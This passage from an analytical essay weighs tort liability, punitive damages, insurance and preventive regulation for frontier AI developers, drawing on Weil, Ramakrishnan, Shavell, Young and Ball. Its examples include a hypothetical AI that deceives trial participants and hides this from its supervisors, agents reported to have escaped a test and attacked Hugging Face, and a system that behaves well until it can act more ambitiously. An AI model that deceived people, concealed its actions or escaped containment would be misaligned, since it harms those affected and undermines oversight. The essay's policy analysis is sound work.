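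A judge rather than a jury would make the decision, because it is a question of law, and different states could reach different answers. Weil would prefer a legislature to settle the matter before the first case, because the expectation of having to pay is what changes companies' behavior. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted such a bill for state legislatures. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In a summary of the bill, the institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence, and that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that cannot fix the model.

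The bill's strict liability rule is narrower than Weil's proposal because it applies to catastrophic harm and would leave most small accidents to existing law. That difference matters because Weil relies on small accidents to expose large risks.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability alone does not deal with harms too large to compensate, because it also depends on someone collecting damages. If an AI system destroyed the legal system, there would be no court to sue in. Even in a smaller disaster, a developer already certain to lose everything has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm might be.

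Weil proposes making developers pay for the large risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Some participants suffer severe side effects and sue. The developer can afford to compensate them for their injuries. But it released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and it could not have been confident that the deception would do no worse harm.

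A court would have to establish four things:

1. The system caused harm that the developer can afford to compensate.
2. The accident is related to a much larger risk, in the sense that precautions against one would also reduce the other.
3. The decision to train or deploy the system carried a certain amount of uninsurable risk, judged by what the developer knew or should have known at the time.
4. This plaintiff should receive a particular share of the money that represents that risk.

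The formula for the share comes from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*P / *C*T) × (*E*P / *E*A)

| Term | Meaning | In the clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Punitive damages for this plaintiff | To be calculated |
| *N* | Uninsurable harm to expect from the developer's decision | $2 billion |
| *C*P | This plaintiff's own loss | $100,000 |
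| *C*T | All the compensable harm to expect from the decision | $10 million |
| *E*P | Effect on the uninsurable risk of precautions against this plaintiff's injury | 1 |
| *E*A | Average of the same effect across all compensable injuries | 1 |

Under Weil's dollar figures, a hundred participants each lose $100,000, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so *N* is $2 billion. Each plaintiff suffered one hundredth of the compensable harm and so receives one hundredth of *N*, or $20 million, in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 in compensatory damages.

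*E*P and *E*A are elasticities. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. In the example, all the injuries have the same cause, so the two terms cancel.

Suppose the system had also misread a dosage table and injured another hundred people, with damages of $100,000 each. Fixing the table would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so the elasticity for these injuries might be 0.2, and the average across all two hundred would be 0.6. Each deceived participant would now receive about $16.7 million and each victim of the dosage error about $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it is awarded for the deception. If every injury carried the same award, a developer might try to reduce its liability by correcting tables without addressing the deception.

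The formula also prevents a developer from reducing its punitive damages just by having fewer small accidents. If better medical screening halved the expected injuries to $5 million, each remaining plaintiff's share would double, and the developer would still owe $2 billion. If instead testing for deception before deployment cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1%, the developer would owe $1 billion, even if just as many participants got hurt.

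In Weil's formula, *C*T is the compensable harm expected in advance, but he suggests that courts can measure it by adding up the harm the system actually did before its developer withdrew it. The two amounts are the same only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a one in ten chance of happening, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, and the formula would award each plaintiff $200 million, or $20 billion in all. The larger sum is correct for deterrence because the developer would pay nothing nine times out of ten. With the shortcut, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

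The correct sum may also be more than the developer has. Weil told Filan that insurance policies currently reach about $10 billion, although his paper used $1 trillion as the limit of what is insurable. He would start with a low limit and let developers show that they can insure more. The loss from extinction would far exceed both figures. At $10 million per life, a figure American regulators use, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and even a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all comes to $80 billion, without counting future generations. Tort awards for a death tend to be lower, partly because they leave out the value of life to the person who died, which Weil also wants them to include.

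American law does not currently allow damages like these. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which few victims of AI accidents could prove. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they could not so easily remove the limit on how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, which courts derive from the federal guarantee of due process. In the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above single-digit ratios would be acceptable. Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. He would also send part of the money to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall for plaintiffs.

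The July breach looks like a candidate for punitive damages. Hugging Face's losses were small enough for OpenAI to pay, but agents that escape a test and attack a third party might do something worse. However, Hugging Face did not sue, and Weil's scheme requires a plaintiff. A possible award in the billions might have changed the mind of its chief executive, Clément Delangue, since lawyers would take such a case for a share of the proceeds.

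### Insurance before deployment

A developer convinced its model is safe will not worry about damages it never expects to pay. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer would cover it at an affordable price or investors would put up enough capital instead. This would give a more cautious party a say in deployment and make the developer pay for the risk from the first day.

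Weil admits that this is partly preventive regulation. Officials would have to estimate the greatest harm each model could do, a task much like the one he thinks they are badly placed to do when they write safety rules. But they would have to produce only that one number, and could leave the choice of precautions to the developer and its insurer.

### Estimating very small probabilities

In the clinical trial, the size of the punitive damages depends on the 0.2% estimate. If one expert tells the jury the figure is 0.02% and another says it is 2%, the damages range from $200 million to $20 billion.

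Weil suggests building the estimate from separate routes to catastrophe. For each route, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that the model would act on that capability. If there is a 10% chance that a model could help make a particular biological weapon, a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would do so if it could, and $1 trillion of potential harm, that route adds $100 million to *N*. The total is a minimum because evaluators will miss some routes.

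He also argues that no policy avoids the problem. A regulator deciding how strict to be implicitly estimates the same risk, and must do so before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen how the system failed. The jury must use that knowledge carefully, because *N* is the risk at the time of the decision. An accident can show what the developer should have noticed, but it does not change how likely a catastrophe was at that time. Jurors who have just listened to the victims may struggle to keep that distinction.

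Weil does not think punitive awards need to be precise. If juries sometimes award too much and sometimes too little, developers will still expect to pay about the right amount. This holds only if developers can afford the high awards. Suppose the correct figure is $6 billion, juries are equally likely to award nothing or $12 billion, and the developer has $10 billion. The average award is right, but the developer expects to pay only $5 billion. Random errors therefore weaken deterrence for the largest risks, the ones punitive damages are meant to reach.

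### Missing and suppressed warnings

The scheme relies on small accidents happening first. In Weil's illustration, if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a developer could insure, or $10 trillion if that sum is $10 billion. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover up to $100 billion, which is far too little for the worst cases.

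Nobody knows the real ratio. Weil sees no strong reason to think that warnings will be rare, but he accepts that a system with a better understanding of its situation might behave well, perhaps causing no minor accidents at all, until it had a chance to do something much more ambitious. If near misses turned out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as governments do for medicines.

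Developers might also make warnings rarer without making catastrophe less likely. The formula deals with a developer that halves its small accidents, but if the developer eliminates them, there is no plaintiff and no punitive award, even if *N* has not changed. A company could also try to avoid lawsuits by keeping a model away from tasks where small failures lead to them, or by quickly paying victims for their silence. Weil expects most efforts to prevent small harms to reduce the large risks as well. That seems reasonable for deception in a clinical trial, but he concedes that the cheapest precautions may not always work this way.

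Ramakrishnan thinks that any tort liability discourages companies from looking for dangers, and that strict liability would only partly solve this as long as evidence of recklessness can still lead to punitive damages. In Weil's version, *N* depends on what the developer should have known as well as what it did know, so a company cannot reduce the award just by refusing to test. But to apply this, a court has to decide what tests a reasonable developer would have run, which is the sort of question strict liability was supposed to avoid.

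### Benefits that developers do not collect

Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits to other people, as in the medicine questions, also applies to whole markets. A developer that would earn the same from consumers as from businesses might abandon consumers, because some will have mental health problems and the lawsuits will be worse. He adds that manufacturers have probably withdrawn useful vaccines because of liability.

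Weil replies that strict liability slows a project down only when the harm it is likely to cause is nearly as large as its benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down. Customers who value the product can pay a higher price. An English judge made a similar argument in 1880, that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. The argument is convincing when the buyers receive most of the benefit, but much less so when strangers do, for example because a model helps a researcher find a treatment. Weil would use subsidies for those cases, but only a subsidy tied to the particular use would change the developer's decision.

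*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to another critic, Kevin Frazier, who fears that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. Frazier also considers it premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI development are still forming. That seems a bigger problem for negligence than for strict liability, because courts applying negligence need those norms to decide what a careful developer would have done.

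Strict liability does less damage to useful products if it covers only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, and not ordinary ones, such as sending emails efficiently. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. An AI system that can attack a power grid on its own is plainly dangerous, but he asks how courts would classify the ability to find weaknesses in complicated software, or in simple software. These capabilities differ in degree, and he thinks judges would end up weighing risks against benefits, as they already do in negligence cases.

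He also points out that publishing a model with hacking abilities could sometimes help defenders more than attackers. A strictly liable developer would pay for the attacks but receive nothing for the defence. This objection is weaker for models that can design pathogens, because the public benefit of releasing them widely is harder to see. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for a short list of capabilities, which a legislature could write and revise more easily than a court could work out case by case.

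### Whether negligence can condemn a release

Weil's most basic complaint about negligence is that courts consider how carefully someone did a thing but not whether she should have been doing it. If he hits a pedestrian with his SUV, he writes, a court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Economists call the first kind of question a matter of care and the second a matter of activity level.

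In the July 2026 manuscript, as quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil says that some AI failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". He thinks negligence "has no purchase" in such cases, because no court can say which precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan calls this inaccurate. He agrees that a court would not condemn a truck driver for taking a longer route because it was prettier, but he attributes this to social norms that tolerate such driving. No similar norm allows a company to release a system that it knows may do serious harm. One can also describe such a release as a careless way of developing AI, so negligence law would cover it even on Weil's terms. In Ramakrishnan's view, a developer that told a jury it could not predict or prevent the danger but released the model anyway would invite punitive damages.

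Two precedents support him. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for putting a drug on the market at all. In a 1951 English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. These cases show that Weil is wrong if he means that carrying on an activity can never itself be negligent.

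But they also show how difficult it would be. The Pennsylvania court was describing a drug the company knew or should have known was "too harmful to be used by anyone", and few people would say that of a general-purpose model that helps millions of users. The woman hit by the cricket ball lost her case because the chance of a ball hitting someone was so small. A developer with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe would make the same argument, although the size of the harm ought to count heavily against it.

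Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raine family. The absence of the first defence is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Weil predicts that a developer will escape liability by showing that it carried out the standard tests, and OpenAI's answer relied on its testing.

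In many cases Weil's and Ramakrishnan's rules would reach the same result. If a chatbot urges a child to kill himself, the developer pays automatically under Weil's rule if it covers that model, and probably pays under Ramakrishnan's because the jury can infer carelessness from the malfunction. A company that releases a model its own tests showed to be dangerous should lose under either rule. The rules differ when releasing the model was a reasonable risk but someone was harmed anyway. Weil would then make the developer pay, while Ramakrishnan would leave the loss with the victim. They also differ when the claimant's only complaint is that the developer should not have released the model. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, she would have to persuade a jury that the model's dangers outweighed all its benefits, which is much harder to prove than a missing safety test.

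Weil says that punitive damages for uninsurable risk could accompany ordinary negligence as well as strict liability. A legislature could therefore keep the fault requirement, which protects useful products, and still make a careless developer pay for having risked a catastrophe.

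## The case for preventive regulation first

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about when a developer should pay, but both of their rules rely mainly on lawsuits that follow an injury. People who would put preventive regulation first think these lawsuits come too late for the worst harms from AI and are unreliable for many smaller ones. Most would still keep lawsuits in a supporting role.

### Shavell's four determinants

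The economist Steven Shavell worked out when regulation beats liability long before frontier AI existed. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice depends on four things:

- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it
- whether that party might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

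A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the first three into a mathematical model. Each party spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident. The accident would do harm *h*, which is larger for some parties than for others. Society wants each party to choose the *x* that makes the total cost of care and expected harm as small as possible:

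*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

But a party that only has to worry about lawsuits minimises its own costs:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *q* is the chance that the victim sues, *y* is everything the party owns, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and those assets. If the victim is certain to sue and the party can pay in full, the two expressions are identical and liability leads the party to spend the right amount on care. Otherwise the party spends too little.

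A regulator avoids this problem by requiring care in advance. However, the regulator in the model cannot see how much harm each party might do, so it has to set one standard for everybody. Its best option is the level that suits a party of average risk. Safer parties then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

Shavell gives an example in which each party could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the regulator would require every party to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows what happens when liability is also available.

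| Assets and chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Parties the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All of them |

In the first two cases, the fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous parties spend more than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore set a low standard and avoid forcing the safest parties to overspend. In the third case, liability is so weak that even the most dangerous parties would do no more than the standard requires, so adding liability to regulation achieves nothing.

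In this model, a party that gets sued always pays, as it would under strict liability. Blame-based liability can further weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm, because the developer pays no damages if a victim sues but cannot prove carelessness, just as if the victim had never sued.

### Applying the determinants to frontier AI

Knowledge is the hardest of the four to apply. Shavell's example of a risk best left to liability is a man cutting down a tree in his garden, because he knows far better than any official whether it might hit his neighbour's garage. Regulation works better when the danger is common knowledge, as with lorries carrying explosives through tunnels, or when judging the danger requires specialist knowledge that an agency is more likely to have.

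According to Ramakrishnan, frontier developers understand their systems much better than regulators do, and better than even academic experts in machine learning. By Shavell's reasoning, this favours liability, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the better-informed party.

But developers may not know enough about the risk, even if they know more than the government. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the risk that the parties do not, and regulation does better when the parties underestimate the danger. An agency that received test results from every developer, along with intelligence about people trying to make biological weapons, might be in that position. Having to set one standard for everyone is also less of a handicap with frontier AI, because the regulator would supervise only a few companies and could study each of them.

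Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the risk. They compare this to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overvalued the prize. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the danger. The developer with the lowest estimate is likely to release first, and the threat of damages does little to deter a company that expects no accident. A compulsory test applies to every developer regardless of its own estimate.

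The second determinant, ability to pay, favours regulation for the largest harms, because damages cannot deter a developer beyond what it owns.

The case for regulation is also stronger when harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many victims, because whoever caused it may escape a lawsuit. Shavell noticed the same problem in pollution and disease, where the harm may also take years to appear. Even a victim who knows whom to sue may decide not to, as Hugging Face did.

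Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, since courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check on companies that may never cause any harm. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) develops this point and suggests that a negligence court, which examines conduct only after harm, should examine it in more detail than a regulator would. The saving is probably small for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers to inspect and together they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new systems. Delays to useful products could cost much more than the inspectors' salaries.

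The four determinants therefore support regulation for catastrophic risks and liability for many ordinary injuries. Shavell similarly would leave everyday accidents mainly to liability and directly regulate serious hazards to health or the environment. This division is difficult to apply to general-purpose AI because the same model can create both kinds of risk.

### Tort law as a gap-filler

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung proposed in May 2024 that tort law should fill the gap until the United States had proper regulation of frontier AI, and then support that regulation.

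Tort law can fill the gap because it already applies. In one hypothetical case resembling the July 2026 breach, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. A court could hold the developer liable for failing to contain the worm even if no legislature had passed a law about AI.

The case for preventive regulation applies mainly to harms that tort law handles badly. If an AI system is used to interfere with an election, there may be no injured person or damaged property to sue over, but a regulator can still require developers to take precautions against such interference.

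Once regulation exists, lawsuits can strengthen it. A developer that breaks a safety rule might have to pay both a fine and damages, which matters most when officials would struggle to detect the violation. Courts also normally treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care rather than as a complete defence, so a developer still has a reason to fix a danger it knows its model has, even if the rules do not mention it. This matches the first two cases in Shavell's example, where the regulator sets a minimum and liability makes many parties do more.

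Governments already combine regulation and liability in this way for aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production. This shows the combination can work, but it is weaker evidence that the balance between the two is right. Shavell saw a rough match between his theory and government practice, but he also thought interest groups had influenced that practice.

### Ramakrishnan's change of view

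In September 2024, four months after the joint article, Ramakrishnan published an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* called "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He argued that detailed government rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared and people understood little about AI safety. By 2026 he was writing that a robust system of preventive regulation was "urgently required".

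Ramakrishnan explains the change in a footnote, writing that understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage but "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging". In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices make known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of its models could. Anthropic delayed the public release of a model in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking, and OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face.

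His change of view is smaller than the two headlines suggest. In the joint article, he had already preferred regulation to liability if the law could use only one, and in the *Wall Street Journal* piece he objected mainly to the timing of regulation. Only one of his two reasons for waiting has gone away. If people still understand little about AI safety, a legislature risks requiring the wrong precautions. His new position is easiest to defend if the first rules mainly require developers to identify the dangers and let someone else check their findings.

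That is largely what he proposes. He thinks getting better information about the risks is plausibly the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and he worries that liability can discourage companies from looking for it. Courts cannot solve this by adjusting liability rules, and he doubts that legislatures could fully solve it by penalizing companies that fail to investigate. California and New York already have transparency laws for frontier developers, but he calls American oversight as a whole "anemic and haphazard".

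### Harm when everyone follows the norms

The philosopher Iris Marion Young gave a different reason to look beyond liability in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). In a liability model, as she describes it, responsibility falls on a particular person whose conduct caused a harm, usually by departing from what is normally acceptable. The model treats the background of ordinary rules and habits as a neutral starting point, but Young argued that this background can itself harm people.

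Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because the building is being redeveloped. She cannot find anywhere affordable near her job. When she finds a flat farther away, the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, which she does not have. She and her children now risk homelessness, although the landlords and agents she dealt with broke no law and mostly treated her decently. Suing one of them would make little sense, because her situation results from many people acting normally in the same housing market.

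Young proposed a social connection model for such cases, in which everyone whose actions help to produce an unjust outcome shares a responsibility to change the process that led to it, even if they are not to blame. This responsibility concerns the future more than the past, and people can discharge it only by acting together. Those who have more power to change the process, or who benefit more from it, may have to do more. She still considered the liability model right for people who commit identifiable wrongs.

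Her argument matters for frontier AI because courts rely on industry custom when they decide what reasonable care requires. Suppose most developers test new models for eight weeks before release. A developer that tests for only two weeks looks careless, and an injured person can cite the other companies' practice as evidence. But if competition gradually leads all of them to cut testing to two weeks, the injured person loses the best evidence of carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that irresponsible practices can spread this way, because a company that cuts corners puts pressure on its competitors to do the same.

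The developers could still be held liable, because the tugboat case established that a court can find a whole industry careless. But the claimant would have to persuade the court, probably with the help of an expert witness, that eight weeks was the right amount when no company was doing it. Many of the available experts used to work for the developers, and some may still own shares in them.

Ramakrishnan suggests one way to make liability depend less on custom. A legislature could impose extra penalties on a developer that causes a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. It could also make the company's directors personally liable. Courts would then compare each developer with the most careful company instead of the average one. But if every developer had cut testing to two weeks, courts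 would have no company with longer testing to use for comparison.

A regulator can require eight weeks even if no company currently does it, and can apply the requirement to all of them on the same day, so no developer falls behind its domestic competitors by being careful. But Young's theory does not prove that regulation is the best form of collective action, and a regulator might copy what the industry already does.

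### What preventive duties would require

In a 2025 paper, Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball described a range of possible regulation, from transparency requirements to the intensive supervision that governments apply to nuclear power. The table lists the main duties that Ramakrishnan, Ball and van der Merwe's group discuss, arranged by how much an agency would need to know to enforce them.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What the agency must judge |
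|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report on its riskiest training, testing and internal use of models, and on dangerous capabilities when they appear | What to ask about |
| Independent evaluation | Investigate serious risks and let outside experts check the work | Which risks matter and who is qualified to test for them |
| Specific precautions | Install safeguards against misuse and protect models from theft | Which precautions work |
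| Licensing | Get permission before developing or releasing certain models | How much risk is acceptable |

Disclosure to the public would let customers, researchers and courts use the information too. Some of it would have to go only to the government, since a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen could itself help someone do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan would include risky internal uses of models in the duty to disclose, which could then cover an accident that happens before any release, like the one in July.

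Independent evaluation already happens, but mostly with the developers' permission. Ramakrishnan notes that evaluators have a strong reason not to upset developers, because they depend on them for access to AI systems. After the July breach, OpenAI chose the week that reviewers from METR and Redwood Research would examine. A law could give evaluators the right to inspect a developer's records and choose the period themselves. It could also bar evaluators from holding shares in the companies they evaluate, though they would probably still have former colleagues there.

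Requiring specific precautions or a license goes further because the government decides what a developer must do or whether it may proceed. A licensing agency could stop a release it considered too dangerous. But it would have to decide before seeing an accident, and much of its evidence would come from the company asking for permission.

### Objections to regulating first

Weil's main objection is that regulators do not know how to make AI safe. This is a serious problem for licensing and for rules about specific precautions, but less so for disclosure and evaluation, because those duties are meant to help the government learn. Judges and juries may also lack the expertise to assess a developer's safety work, although they at least know what went wrong in the case before them.

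Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The risk is high for AI because an agency would need technical staff, and many of the best-qualified people work for the developers or might want to later. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that companies would find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one central agency. But wealthy developers can hire lawyers in every state, and business groups have long lobbied legislatures to restrict tort claims. Ramakrishnan's answer is to keep tort liability as a backstop even after substantial regulation is in place.

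Critics also say that regulation moves too slowly for a technology that changes every few months. A court can judge each case on its facts, without waiting for an agency to update its rules. But courts develop new law only when suitable cases reach them, and a lawsuit that does not settle can take years to reach a final judgment. Developers may therefore wait a long time to learn what reasonable care requires. An agency can revise a testing requirement as soon as researchers find a flaw in it, although political opposition or legal challenges may delay the change.

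The last objection is that early rules may be the wrong ones. A legislature might require an expensive test that later turns out to miss the main danger, and companies might keep running it because the law requires it. Large developers could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, which might reduce competition. One response is to require developers to investigate particular risks but let them choose the methods, with outside experts checking whether those methods are sound. Another is to keep the legal minimum modest and rely on liability to encourage further precautions, as in Shavell's example, but this works only for harms that developers can pay for.

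The harm done by a regulatory mistake also depends on the duty imposed. An unnecessary test wastes money and perhaps a few months, which may be acceptable for a better chance of noticing that a model can help someone start an epidemic. Licensing mistakes can do much more harm, because an overcautious agency might keep a useful medical model from patients for years. The case for regulating now is therefore stronger for disclosure and independent evaluation than for general licensing, and licensing is easier to justify for a few extremely dangerous capabilities than for every new frontier model.

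## Does liability displace regulation, or regulation displace liability?

Most people who want preventive regulation first would keep lawsuits as a backstop, but supporters of certification would protect developers from some lawsuits if they accept private oversight. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies check whether frontier developers meet high safety standards, and that the law shield developers from certain tort claims if they pass. Ball, who also wrote with Ramakrishnan about preventive duties, was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored a similar bill in California.

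### How certification would work

Under Ball's proposal, a legislature would create a commission to license several private certifying bodies. A developer could sign up with any of them or stay out of the scheme. The body it chose would write technical standards and audit the developer once a year. He wants the bodies to compete so that they try different ways of testing models and have a reason to keep costs down. He takes much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

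A certified developer would have a safe harbour from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. If a criminal used such a model to write malware and emptied a firm's bank account, the firm could not sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. But the safe harbour would not cover harm caused by a model that the developer was running itself. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding strangers. Hugging Face could therefore have sued OpenAI over the July breach even if OpenAI had been certified. Statutes such as those on civil rights and consumer protection would still apply.

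The safe harbour would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifying body could also withdraw it from a developer that broke the body's standards. If the certifying body itself was negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Ball includes this last rule to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier. If companies A and B both choose a lax certifier and B's model causes serious harm, A can lose its safe harbour too.

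If one body certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose careful developers to lawsuits along with careless ones. Ball leaves open whether a revocation would apply to injuries that had already happened. If it did not, the people injured by B's model would gain nothing from it.

Ball also considers weaker versions of the safe harbour. It could cover harm only up to a fixed amount, such as $500 million of property damage. Or certification could create a rebuttable presumption, so that a court would assume the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. A claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption might change little. It would matter more under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, because a developer could use its certification to counter an inference of carelessness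 drawn from its model's behaviour.

### Why Ball and Frazier distrust lawsuits

Ball accepts that developers should bear some of the cost of the harm their models do to outsiders, but he objects to holding them liable in tort for what their customers do. He compares AI to electricity, railways and the telephone network, which people use for many purposes. An electricity company may be liable if a badly maintained power line starts a fire, but nobody sues it over a fraud committed on a computer it powers. American law generally protects the providers of such technologies from claims over misuse and relies on statutes and regulation instead. AI has an even wider range of uses, and Ball fears that a court could call almost any harm foreseeable.

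A weakness of the comparison is that an electricity company cannot see what its customers are doing, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can detect suspicious requests, refuse them and close accounts. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the precautions a good system should encourage.

His argument applies better to models that developers publish for anyone to copy. He thinks any liability for misuse of those models would amount to strict liability, because a claimant could always point to safeguards that only a closed model can have. A court applying negligence properly would also weigh the benefits of publishing the model, but some juries might not do this well.

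Ball's other objections concern how the tort system works in practice. Courts have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Most cases end in settlement or dismissal, so they produce few precedents to guide developers. Lawyers also have a reason to sue the richest company involved instead of the most culpable one. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus injured an American, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whether or not it was much to blame. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme.

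In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas is more concerned about who makes the rules. He considers lawsuits like the one against Character.AI "unquestionably warranted", but doubts that judges have the technical knowledge to shape AI policy through them. He has similar doubts about state governments. When he wrote, legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI-related bills, most of them in the states, and some used phrases such as "unreasonable risk" that nobody had clearly defined. Small developers may not be able to pay for the lawyers they would need to follow all these rules, as large ones can. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* makes the same point about start-ups and non-profits. Frazier wants Congress to stop the states from creating fifty different systems.

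The cost to small firms is a good argument against applying complicated rules to every AI company. It is a weaker argument against rules that cover only frontier developers, which are few and mostly rich. Certification also costs money, and a small firm that could not afford it would face lawsuits that its certified competitors avoided. Ball hopes specialised certifiers would emerge to serve such firms.

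### What victims would give up

Whether certification is a good trade depends on how much the lost claims are worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse claims would cost a developer $100 million a year, of which $50 million would reach victims, and that certification would cost $60 million a year. The developer would save $40 million a year by getting certified, and victims as a group would be better off if the audits prevented more than $50 million of harm a year.

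Now suppose judges dismiss most misuse claims early, as Ramakrishnan thinks they may need to, so the claims cost the developer only $20 million a year. Victims would then give up very little, but the developer would lose money by signing up. The safe harbour is a strong incentive only when victims would give up valuable claims. Ball also expects certification to help developers sell to cautious corporate customers. If that were reason enough to sign up, the public could have the audits without giving up any claims.

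The trade looks best for catastrophic risks. Ball had already conceded, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because managers tend not to think about such extreme costs. An audit that checked for those dangers could improve safety more than the threat of a lawsuit. The threat works better for smaller injuries, which a developer can pay for, and victims of those injuries have more to lose by giving up their claims. Ball's framework has no fund to pay people who would lose their claims, although he cites the vaccine programme as a more efficient way of compensating victims.

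In the same essay, Ball warned developers not to assume that software companies will remain hard to sue. American judges created much of modern product liability without waiting for legislatures, and they could extend it to AI. A developer that expects this has a reason to accept oversight now in exchange for protection.

### Weil's reply to Frazier

In a June 2025 reply to Frazier, Weil adds to his argument that liability is a good fit for a government that does not know how to make AI safe. Legislators who write a safety rule have to agree on roughly how large the risk is, and experts disagree profoundly about this. Weil argues that under liability nobody has to settle the question in advance, because the amount a developer pays depends on the injuries that occur. This works for ordinary compensation, but less well for the punitive damages he proposes, which depend on an estimate of the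 chance of a catastrophe.

Weil also thinks Frazier exaggerates the problem of differing state rules. The basic elements of negligence are much the same across the country. In Weil's view, strict liability avoids the problem entirely because it does not require developers to do anything in particular. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has the same reason to be careful in every state.

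This is a good answer to the complaint about compliance costs, but some differences between states would remain. One state might hold frontier developers strictly liable while its neighbour requires proof of carelessness, and they might cap damages differently. A developer that sells nationwide would still need lawyers to estimate what an accident in each state could cost.

Weil accepts that there is a case for a single federal liability rule, but he objects to cancelling state rules without replacing them, which he thinks a moratorium supported by Frazier would have done. Frazier expects court rulings to be the default way of dealing with harm from AI if Congress sets no clear rules. They therefore disagree more about whether states should give courts new rules to apply than about what courts will do in the near future.

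### Whether lawsuits weaken the case for new laws

Liability could displace regulation politically, because legislators who can point to the courts may feel less need to pass preventive laws. Companies may encourage this view. Ramakrishnan's 2024 article calls tort law the best way to regulate AI. One proposed federal law states in its findings that tort law suits fast-changing AI better than fixed regulations or licensing, although its drafters also favoured transparency rules for the largest developers.

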